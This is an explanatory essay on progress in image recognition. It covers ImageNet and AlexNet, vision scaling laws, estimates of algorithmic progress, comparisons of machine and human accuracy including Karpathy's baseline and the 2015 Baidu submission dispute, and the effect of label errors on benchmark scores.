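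Convolutional networks had been well known since the 1990s but didn't take over, partly because researchers still lacked key tricks for training deep networks, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Most people in computer vision worked on hand-designed features instead. The textbook argues that this was reasonable because a cleaner dataset or slightly better features improved accuracy more than a new learning algorithm did.

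People disagree about how much credit the algorithms deserve. A forum comment, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, argues that Yann LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method in 1989, and credits the engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger and built the services that supplied pictures and labels. A 2022 experiment by Andrej Karpathy, described by Erdil and Besiroglu, supports giving the algorithms more credit. Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and added modern techniques one by one, which cut the error by more than half with no extra data or computation. However, some of those techniques came after AlexNet, and reading digits with a small network is very different from sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

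Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can't settle the matter. For a network like AlexNet trained on only 11,540 images, about a dozen per class, it predicts 58% accuracy, which is almost certainly far too high. They warn against using it so far outside the range of their data. Shapley values wouldn't help either, because if no two of the three ingredients would have produced any of the leap without the third, each gets exactly one third of the credit, whatever the ingredients are.

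Gradual growth in the inputs can still produce a sudden jump in the best score. A convolutional network that improved steadily but remained behind the Fisher vectors would not have changed the best score until it overtook them. The contest results don't show how well such a network would have done in 2010 or 2011, and some of the jump may have occurred because nobody had trained one at that scale before.

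Faster growth in computing power partly explains the faster pace after 2012. The computation used to train notable machine-learning systems doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. Researchers spent more on computation because they now had a method that kept improving as it grew.

### Scaling laws for vision

Experiments that vary the inputs on purpose give a cleaner view than a collection of published systems. Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and use attention to relate them to each other. The models ranged from 5 million to 2 billion parameters, the training sets from 1 million to 3 billion images, and the budgets from less than one day on one core of a Google AI chip to over 10,000 such core-days. For the best use of each budget, the error on ImageNet followed

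$$E = a\,(C+d)^{-b} + c,$$

where C now stands for training computation. The exponent b sets how quickly the error falls, and a sets its general level. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d matters only for tiny budgets: even a trivial model gets some answers right, so the error can't grow without limit as C shrinks towards zero.

With the made-up values a = 0.3, b = 0.3, c = 0.1 and d = 0.03, the formula gives:

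| Compute | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 82% | 86% | 88% |

This is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, with a long upper tail. A power law with a limit at each end produces this shape without a logistic function. In the real data, the plain power law held over more than a hundredfold range of compute before the largest models began to perform worse than it predicts.

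The other inputs have to grow along with compute. In one test, Zhai and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted only a final layer, using ten labelled ImageNet pictures per class. A large model never got below 27% error when trained on 30 million images, however long the training, but it reached 19% with larger collections. The smallest model did equally badly with any amount of data. The largest still improved when the collection grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) cites this work as evidence that data limits vision models even at that scale. Large models also learned more from each image, and the smallest needed nearly 100 times as many images to match a large one on the ten-picture test.

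These results fit the general form of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which extra compute stops helping when data is scarce. They also show why it is risky to treat the inputs as separate causes, since extra compute helps much more when there are also a billion images to train on.

Performance also depends on a network's shape. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) found that smaller vision transformers with better proportions of depth and width can match larger ones trained with the same compute. It also notes that simple power laws hold only along the frontier of best-designed models. Making a model bigger on a fixed compute budget can make it worse.

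### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Recent work on language models has raised doubts about what estimates of algorithmic progress measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from older networks to transformers, made the model less than ten times more efficient at that scale.

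The missing gains seem to depend on size. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time) to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress came more in bursts than the smooth averages suggest.

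Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used under 10¹⁷ operations, but their conclusions are extrapolated to 10²³. It also suggests that better data may account for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports this for small language models. Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. They warn that carefully selecting text may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were useful because they made large training runs possible.

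If gains grow with scale, the measured pace of progress also depends on which design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a design that halves the compute a transformer needs at every scale. It brings no further progress over ordinary transformers after its introduction, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year simply because compute budgets grow.

No one has repeated these experiments for image classifiers, but there are hints of the same effect. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer with the computing budget of LeCun's 1989 network, and it performed poorly. A design that works best at 2020 budgets would have seemed a poor choice at much smaller ones. A single halving time for all of vision, whether 9 months or 16, is therefore at best an average over the budgets that people happened to use.

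Progress doesn't always need more training compute. In November 2026, AP reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and believed that help from AI was a large factor.

### A stack of S-curves or one trend

In one popular account, image recognition has advanced through a series of S-curves. Each method improves quickly, reaches its limit and gives way to the next: hand-designed features, then convolutional networks, then large pretrained transformers. *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) gives roughly this account, with AlexNet as the symbol of the first shift.

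The first handover fits well, since progress sped up after AlexNet's win and the field quickly changed methods. By 2014, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, by Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, predicted that learned features would soon replace hand-designed ones, though it said that researchers understood learned features much less well. The record doesn't show the older methods reaching a limit, as they were still improving in 2013 when most people abandoned them.

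The second handover, from convolutional networks to transformers, is much less clear. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that it needed two to four times less compute than residual networks for the same performance, but those networks were of an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional network and found that it matched or outperformed transformers of similar size. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and needed less than a quarter of the computation of ViT-G/14, Zhai and colleagues' largest model.

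The closest comparison at large scale is by Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained a purely convolutional design, NFNet, on 4 billion labelled images before adapting it to ImageNet, and estimated what the published transformers would have cost on the same type of chip:

| Network | Type | Training, in thousand core-hours | Top-1 accuracy |
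|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

A change to the final training stage took the NFNet to 90.4%. The networks used slightly different image collections, and NFNets run less well on other chips, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, two very different designs reached the same accuracy with about the same compute, which is evidence against a separate S-curve for transformers. Without outside images, the best NFNet result was 86.8%. The extra 3.6 points came with the larger collection and budget.

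The record scores don't show a second jump like AlexNet's either. ViT-G/14 set a record of 90.45% in 2021, but the best earlier result in Zhai and colleagues' comparison was 90.2%, from a convolutional network. From ResNet-101 in 2015 to ViT-G/14, the log-odds of top-1 accuracy rose by about 0.17 a year, around half the pace of 2012 to 2015, even with the outside data.

The rival account is that progress followed a steady trend. Constantin's *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) gave a reason to expect this. If the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line while computers improve exponentially, each doubling of computing power cuts the error by the same proportion. The efficiency gains that Hernandez and Brown found were regular enough to surprise most of the researchers who saw them. But they measured only convolutional networks, so their trend couldn't have shown a break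 between methods. Erdil and Besiroglu's model also can't settle the question, because it assumes a constant pace.

The evidence better supports one real change of method, in 2012, than it supports either account. After that, accuracy rose with compute and data along much the same curve for both convolutional networks and transformers, with diminishing returns. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) notes that transformers have nevertheless replaced convolutional networks in most vision work, sometimes in hybrid form. Smith and colleagues suggest a practical reason, which is that the same components can handle both pictures and text, an advantage that ImageNet scores don't measure.

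## When machines passed human accuracy

The human reference score on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, is the result of one person labelling 1,500 test images. He was Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in the Stanford lab that organised the contest. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built for the task, which showed each picture beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class. The user had to pick five classes for each picture. The lab first considered hiring online workers or students, but the task was too hard even for colleagues who knew the contest well. They kept overlooking classes and got up to 13–15% of the images wrong, even after Karpathy used the predictions of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, to shorten the list to about 100. So he trained himself on 500 validation images and then labelled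 the 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute.

GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8% on the same images, 1.7 points higher than Karpathy's 5.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the comparison, calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Karpathy's figure is uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction, because 1,500 images is a small sample.

A second expert practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. In almost half of those mistakes, the expert hadn't thought of the right class. The two experts had 204 images in common, and both failed on only five of them. Counting an image as correct if either expert got it gives an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. This comparison favours the humans somewhat, since two people with five guesses each can name up to ten classes while the machine names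 five. With only five failures, the true combined human error could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

These scores all come from people who had practised. The usual source for beginners' scores is AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people, some of them friends of the researchers, tried Karpathy's web page without a time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%.

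### A date for each line

The year machines passed people depends on which of these scores one uses. The table compares each score with the ImageNet record for systems trained only on the supplied images.

| Human line | Top-5 error | First machine result below it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five untrained people | 26% | 25.8% | 2011 |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 16.4% | 2012 |
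| Second trained annotator | 12.0% | 11.7% | 2013 |
| Best untrained person | 11% | 6.7% | 2014 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 4.94% | 2015 |
| Either of the two annotators | 2.4% | 2.25% | 2017 |

The best untrained person did better than the second trained annotator, which shows how much patience matters when there is no time limit. The last row is also unreliable because those 204 images were probably easier than average. GoogLeNet's error on them was well below its 6.7% on the whole test. Scaling the human error up in proportion gives about 3.3%, which machines passed in 2016.

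By February 2015, several groups had reported errors below 5.1%, and Karpathy added a note to his post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error by spending more time and learning more classes. He guessed that a team of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. The 2016 winner reached 2.99%, but no winner had gone below 2% when the contest ended.

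### The race in 2015

The first published result under 5.1% came from Microsoft researchers in Beijing, whose 2015 paper *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test images. They let the network learn how strongly its units respond to negative inputs, where the standard design outputs zero. They also found better starting weights, which let them train very deep networks from scratch. The reported result combined six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, so no individual network had yet matched Karpathy.

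Other systems passed human accuracy within months. *Deep Image* (2015), by Wu, Yan and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, lists an error rate of 4.82% for a Google system, also from February, and 4.58% for Baidu's own, from May. Microsoft's ResNet then won that year's contest with 3.57%.

The first three results were too close to Karpathy's score to count as clear wins, because his score had a standard error of 0.57 points. Microsoft's 4.94% was 0.16 points lower, about a quarter of a standard error, and Baidu's was a little less than one standard error lower. ResNet's was 2.7 standard errors lower, so the first convincing win came at the end of 2015, about ten months after the first announcement.

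Baidu's result also led to a dispute about the rules. The test server allowed two submissions a week, so that teams couldn't tune their systems to the hidden labels. In a June statement, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit for that period would have been about 48. More than 40 submissions fell within five days in March. The organisers said that Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' results, and asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months.

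A team can improve its score through repeated testing, either by submitting many similar systems and reporting the luckiest or by using the test scores to decide what to build next. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quoted Matthew Zeiler, head of the rival company Clarifai, who called the affair "pretty bad" and said it was exactly why the contest kept its test set on a separate server. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist whose name was on the apology. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team hadn't broken any rules and the allegation of cheating was baseless.

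Luck alone probably helped Baidu only slightly. If 200 equally good systems made independent errors on 100,000 images, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 points, less than Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. Systems from one team also tend to fail on the same images, which would make the gain from picking the best one even smaller. Using the scores to guide development could have added more, but the submission counts don't show how much. Microsoft and Google had already gone below 5.1%, so the dispute affects who held the record in May but not when machines passed Karpathy.

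### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts divides the history into three stages: more than 14 years from the first attempt to beginner level, three years from beginner to trained level, and more than five years beyond trained level.

The length of the first stage depends almost entirely on the starting year. AI Impacts gets 14 years by starting in 1998, the year it gives for LeNet, a convolutional network that read handwritten digits. No system could have been tested on ImageNet then, because the collection appeared in 2009. Starting with the first ImageNet contest shortens the stage to two years, while starting with PASCAL VOC in 2005 makes it seven and starting with LeCun's earlier digit reader of 1989 makes it 23. AI Impacts says it doesn't know when the first successful image classifiers appeared, and it gives the 14 years only as a minimum.

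The three-year stage is more reliable, but it depends on the choice of beginner. It would be four years if measured from the weakest of the five untrained people and one year if measured from the best. The last stage is the time from 2015 to when AI Impacts wrote its page, rather than a true crossing time, so measured today it would be more than eleven years.

Another review of the same contest, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, gives three years from first attempt to beginner, two from beginner to average, and two from average to superhuman, starting in 2010. It defines a beginner as someone with about twice Karpathy's error and a superhuman system as one with half of it. Karpathy's score therefore counts as average, whereas AI Impacts uses it as the top of the human range. The two sets of intervals differ mostly because of these definitions.

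### Why it looked sudden

Measured in log-odds, the gap between the median untrained person and Karpathy, who had trained for the task, was less than a fifth of the distance machines had to cover from random guessing to Karpathy's score. The untrained person scored 81% and Karpathy 94.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points or 1.47 units of log-odds. Random guessing gives 0.5%, which is 6.7 units below the untrained person.

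How quickly machines passed human accuracy depended as much on timing as on the width of the range of human scores. Between 2011 and 2015 the record rose by an average of 0.56 units a year, a pace that would cross a range of 1.47 units in 2.6 years. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, the same range would have taken about 12 years, and at the pace after 2015 about six. Machines happened to reach human scores during the fastest years of the contest, when the existing trend was enough to take them from worse than most beginners to better than the best-known expert in about three years.

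The human range is narrow partly because of who was tested. The five untrained people were patient volunteers who could take as long as they liked, and the expert gave up after 1,500 images. At the faster pace, machines would take about five years to go from the level of the weakest volunteer to Karpathy's limit of 2%. That is still fast compared with limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, where *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that AI took 18 years to go from above-average to superhuman play.

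Programs also passed Karpathy's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. He scored 94% in about 2011, when the best program scored about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, he guessed that programs might reach 85–90%. He later added that the prediction was "way off", because by 2015 the best result was 95%.

### Traffic signs in 2011

Machines had beaten people on a public image test four years before the ImageNet result. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark consists of 51,840 pictures of signs in 43 classes, which its organisers took from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) tested people on it much more thoroughly than anyone had on ImageNet. The researchers divided the 12,630 test images among 32 people, who averaged 98.84%. They also gave eight people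 the same 500 practice images and had the best of the eight label the whole test set, with a score of 99.22%.

In the final, a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA scored 99.46%. It made about 68 mistakes on 12,630 images, compared with 99 for the best person and 147 at the average human rate. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber of the IDSIA team say their method beat humans "by a factor of two". This is true of the average person, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many mistakes as the machine.

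The machine's margin over the best person is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.014 suggests. Stallkamp and colleagues used a test that treats each picture as independent, but the pictures come in sets of 30, taken as the car approached one sign, so the 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the machine's mistakes. With so few signs, one or two difficult ones could have changed the size of the lead considerably.

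An earlier online round partly supports the result. Sermanet and LeCun (2011) report in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* that the two best entries scored 98.98% and 98.97%, against 98.81% for people. But in the final, their network scored 98.31%, below the human average. Only one team clearly passed people that year, though INI's leaderboard for the benchmark, *GTSRB results*, later included a network that scored 99.71%.

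People scored lower than the machine mainly because some pictures were tiny and blurred. More than 70% of the best person's mistakes were on speed limit signs, often because the digits were hard to tell apart at low resolution. The same person made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across, and did slightly better than the machine on danger signs. The test also showed one frame at a time, while a driver would see each sign grow larger as the car approached.

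A simple linear classifier using hand-designed features already scored 95.68%, so this crossing didn't follow a long climb from near zero either. When ordinary methods start that close to human accuracy, a gain of a few points is enough to put a machine ahead.

### Different mistakes

On ImageNet, a machine and a person could have similar totals while failing on different pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the mistakes that Karpathy and GoogLeNet made on the 1,500 images. The main causes were:

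| Cause | Karpathy (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Didn't think of the right class | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Most of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing the class list well enough. Without the 46 mistakes in the first two rows, his error would have been 2.0%, the same as his optimistic limit for a team of experts. Forgetting some of the 1,000 names was not a problem for GoogLeNet, but it could miss an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. People familiar with pens would not need training to recognize the quill.

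Microsoft's network made no mistakes on the test images of 113 classes, but it missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that the score does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects like those in PASCAL VOC. Microsoft made a bolder claim in its announcement, saying that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the objects in the challenge.

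### Five people and better labels

A stricter comparison five years later produced a different result. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) allowed one guess instead of five and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture. A system could no longer get every turtle right by naming all five of ImageNet's turtle classes, and it was not penalized for answering "gown" for a wedding picture officially labeled "picket fence".

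Three of the researchers first checked every answer that 72 published models had given on about 40,000 images. They found more than one correct label on 18.2% of the ImageNet images they reviewed. (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a 2026 relabelling by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, puts this share at a third and finds about 12% of the original labels wrong.) Five of the researchers then trained for about two months, wrote a guide to the confusing classes, and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from the new test set that Recht and colleagues had built by the same procedure. The typical participant spent 36 hours on the task.

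The table gives the accuracy of two models and of the lowest- and highest-scoring people on the ImageNet images. "Objects" excludes animals and other living things.

| | ImageNet, all | New test, all | ImageNet, objects | New test, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model, 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
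| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On all ImageNet images, the best model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, beat two of the five people and lost to the other three. Shankar and colleagues conclude that all five people were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. By this measure, models did not reach the human range until about 2020, and they still had not passed the most accurate person.

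Even the lowest-scoring person beat the best model on pictures of objects. Nine of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong showed dogs, and the tenth showed a monkey. The pictures that every model got wrong included one of a cup and one of a nail.

On the new test set, every person scored within one point of their ImageNet result, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. People therefore seem to handle small changes in how pictures are collected better than the models of 2020 did. A model could match people on the original test and still be several points behind them on pictures from almost the same source.

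The set-up may have favoured people. The researchers took the test and also judged which labels were correct, so they shared a view of where one class ends and the next begins. Three of them had also seen the images during the first review. They waited six months before training, and mixed model answers with human ones when they checked the final labels. The two who had never seen the images also beat the best model, although one of them led by only 0.2 points on ImageNet. Memory is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the researchers still had the advantage of having written the guide.

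### Harder pictures and limited time

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to use pictures that are hard to see instead of hard to name. ObjectNet, the set of photographs taken in people's homes, removes some of the clues that models can use, such as an object's usual background. *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2024) reports that ObjectNet exposed a gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance in real settings, and that models then improved as developers started using the dataset.

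In the viewing-time experiment by Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, people saw a picture flash up and chose from only 50 object names, so they did not need to know 120 breeds of dog. Larger models did considerably better than smaller ones on pictures that people recognised from a short flash, but improved less on those that needed a longer one. CLIP models, which are trained on pictures together with text, came closer to the human pattern.

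Viewing time is thus another part of Karpathy's trade-off. He spent about a minute on a picture, the people in the 2020 study spent a median of 26 seconds, and the longest flash lasted 10 seconds. A model usually uses the same amount of computation on every picture. Without a set viewing time, there is no single human score for a machine to pass.

### The claim today

In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson objects to the claim in Stanford's AI Index for 2024 that machines passed humans in image classification in 2015. He accepts that a machine beat a human baseline on a benchmark, but complains that readers, including journalists at *Nature*, took this to mean that AI beats humans. He points out that one student's score was still the baseline a decade later, and that machines make mistakes no person would, such as taking a king crab for a strawberry.

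Those are good objections, but some of Karlsson's evidence is weaker. He fooled Google's image service with all three pictures he tried, which proves that it can fail but not how often. He also takes the models' lower scores on Recht and colleagues' new test set to mean that they are good only at the specific pictures in ImageNet, but that doesn't fit the smaller drop among newer models. The comparison with people supports the narrower claim that the new pictures were harder for machines but not for humans.

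By contrast, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates image classification as "Superhuman (usually)", because machines sort large numbers of pictures faster and in most cases more accurately than people. It still predicts failures where context matters, such as telling a man from a statue of a man. Simon Kornblith, a researcher at Anthropic whom Gordon quotes, takes a position between the two. He agrees that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, but says that much of the difficulty of those benchmarks comes from obscure subject matter. He says the best systems are still slightly behind humans on pictures that people need time to recognise.

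Kornblith's description fits the evidence best. Machines passed a trained person at picking five possible names for a picture from a list of 1,000, partly because they could tell dog breeds apart. People stayed ahead on ordinary objects until at least 2020. That lead was four points or less on the original pictures, and the models compared are now more than six years old, so it is a poor guide to whether people would still be ahead today.

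## Why the curves flatten

After 2015, the ImageNet record rose less than half as fast in log-odds as it had before, so the 100% limit can't be the whole reason for the slowdown. Faults in the test's labels could have hidden further gains, technical progress may have slowed, or researchers may have turned to other problems, and the record curve would look much the same in each case.

### What wrong labels do to a score

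Suppose a share q of a test's labels is wrong. A system has an error of t on the correctly labelled images, and on the rest it matches the wrong label with probability a. Its measured error is

$$(1-q)\,t + q\,(1-a).$$

Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong (q = 2%) and a system never matches a wrong label (a = 0). A true error of 1% gives a measured error of about 3%. If the system halves its true error to 0.5%, the measured error falls only to about 2.5%. True accuracy rises by 0.70 in log-odds, but measured accuracy rises by less than 0.2.

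The same wrong labels distort earlier results only a little. Halving a true error of 20% raises the true log-odds of a correct answer by 0.81 and the measured log-odds by 0.72. Wrong labels can therefore flatten the end of a curve while systems improve at a steady pace.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

ImageNet's organisers collected pictures by searching the web for each class name. They showed online workers the pictures and a definition of the class, and asked whether each picture contained such an object. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.8% because of sampling error.

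Later studies found far more label errors. A likely reason is that a label can seem right until one sees the alternatives. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give the example of a picture labelled "quill" that shows a feather boa. They had models propose labels for all 50,000 validation images, and kept the original label for the roughly half on which every model agreed with it. For the other 24,889, five people judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight at a time. The resulting set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), accepts one or more labels for 46,837 images and leaves out the 3,163 for which no proposal survived. The original label is among the accepted ones for only 90% of the remaining images.

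In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for errors more selectively, using a trained network's predictions to flag 5,440 images with suspicious labels. Five online workers then judged each image. In 2,916 cases, fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label. Those cases make up 5.8% of the validation set, which is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged images. Experts who reviewed a sample of the unflagged images found fault with 16% of the labels, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

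More than half of the faults in the unflagged sample were pictures that showed both the labelled object and another valid one. Excluding these pictures from both samples lowers the estimate to about 9%. This is close to the 10% disagreement in ReaL and the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in 2026, when seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set. About one label in ten therefore seems to be wrong, some thirty times the organisers' figure.

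The exact number depends on the reviewers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared earlier relabelling projects and found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one project. The projects agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation images, a little over half of those they had in common.

Animals are especially difficult to label. Beyer and colleagues trusted their raters so little on animals that they counted the original label as a sixth vote, and ReaL therefore probably keeps some of the old mistakes. No wildlife expert had taken part in creating ImageNet. With the help of ecologists, *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined its 269 classes of wild animals and judged 11.5% of them unclearly defined and 11.9% overlapping with other classes.

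### Pictures with several right answers

A good system can lose points on a correctly labelled image if the image also contains objects from other classes. In one validation image labelled "computer mouse", Kisel and colleagues counted objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. The image has that label because a search for "computer mouse" returned it.

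Estimates of the share of validation images with several valid labels range from 11% to 33%, depending largely on how hard the annotators looked. Volkov and colleagues, who found the highest share, at first asked annotators to label every visible object. When annotators began zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide, the team asked them to label only objects that stand out at first sight.

Some classes are also near-duplicates. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kisel and colleagues classified the training images labelled "laptop" using a model that matches pictures with text. The model assigned 45% of them to "notebook" and 36% to "laptop".

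The training and validation images don't always match. The "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, and 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires.

Pictures with several valid objects probably had little effect on the contest's results up to 2017, because the contest allowed five guesses per picture. They probably matter much more for the top-1 scores that researchers have reported since.

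### Systems that learn the faults

About 12% of the validation labels are wrong, so a system that identified every image correctly would have a top-1 score of about 88%. The best systems have passed 91% because they can learn which wrong label to expect. The training images went through the same labelling procedure as the validation images and contain the same kinds of errors.

Beyer and colleagues compared networks with an imaginary system that knows every valid label for a picture and picks one at random. For pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, this system would match the original label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2019, matched it 71% of the time. It had learned both what a desktop computer looks like and when ImageNet uses that label for a cluttered desk.

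The 2026 relabelling gives a way to estimate the size of this effect. Volkov and colleagues rejected the original label and found a better one for 4,150 images. The published totals for EVA-02, a leading network trained on ImageNet, imply that it gave the rejected label on at least a third of these images. On about another third, it gave a label that the annotators accepted. As a result, the new labels changed its score by only 0.05 points.

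Models that did not train on ImageNet's labels did not learn the errors in them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a partial relabelling of 625 classes raised the score of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that accepts pictures, from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's score stayed at about 90%. The new labels aren't perfect. When annotators re-examined difficult images on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

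Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on only the images for which workers had agreed on a corrected label. NASNet ranked first with the original labels but 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. But this comparison favours the ResNet family, because each corrected label was the guess of the ResNet-50 that had flagged the image. When the networks were ranked on the whole validation set, removing the errors did not change the order.

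Label errors therefore hide some real improvement but also raise scores when models learn patterns specific to the labelling procedure.

### Whether better labels restore the pace

If faulty labels caused the slowdown, it should disappear when one rescores the same systems with better labels. Beyer and colleagues published both scores for systems going back to AlexNet, so it is possible to check:

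| System | Year | Original labels | ReaL labels | Yearly gain in log-odds, original | Yearly gain in log-odds, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.4% | 62.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 78.2% | 84.8% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| BiT-L | 2019 | 87.6% | 90.5% | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The slowdown is larger when measured with better labels. Progress after 2015 was about half as fast as before on the original labels and about a third as fast on the reassessed (ReaL) labels. It slowed even though BiT-L was trained on about 300 million images from outside the benchmark.

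Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across all their systems. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the systems, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

Wrong labels can't explain the slowdown in top-1 accuracy between 2015 and 2019. ReaL has faults of its own, but if they had caused the whole slowdown in the last column, they would account for about 8.8 of BiT-L's 9.5 points of error. An average of three top systems, which had a ReaL error of 8.8% in 2020, would then have been a perfect classifier, yet human raters still found clear errors among the remaining mistakes of such systems.

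The contest's top-5 record is harder to judge. If the labels made about 1.8% of the test images impossible to get right, they would account for the entire slowdown, because the corrected pace after 2015 would match the pace before it. Four out of five of the 2017 winner's remaining mistakes would then be due to the labels. With the organisers' figure of 0.3%, the slowdown would be almost unchanged, with a pace of 0.58 a year before 2015 and 0.27 after. The true value is probably higher than 0.3%, because the organisers' check missed many errors, but a wrong label counts against a system only if none of its five guesses matches it.

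### What the remaining mistakes look like

Faulty labels matter more as scores approach 90%, because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake made by a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used the roughly 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had recorded all valid labels. Even when any of those labels counted as correct, the model appeared to have made 676 mistakes.

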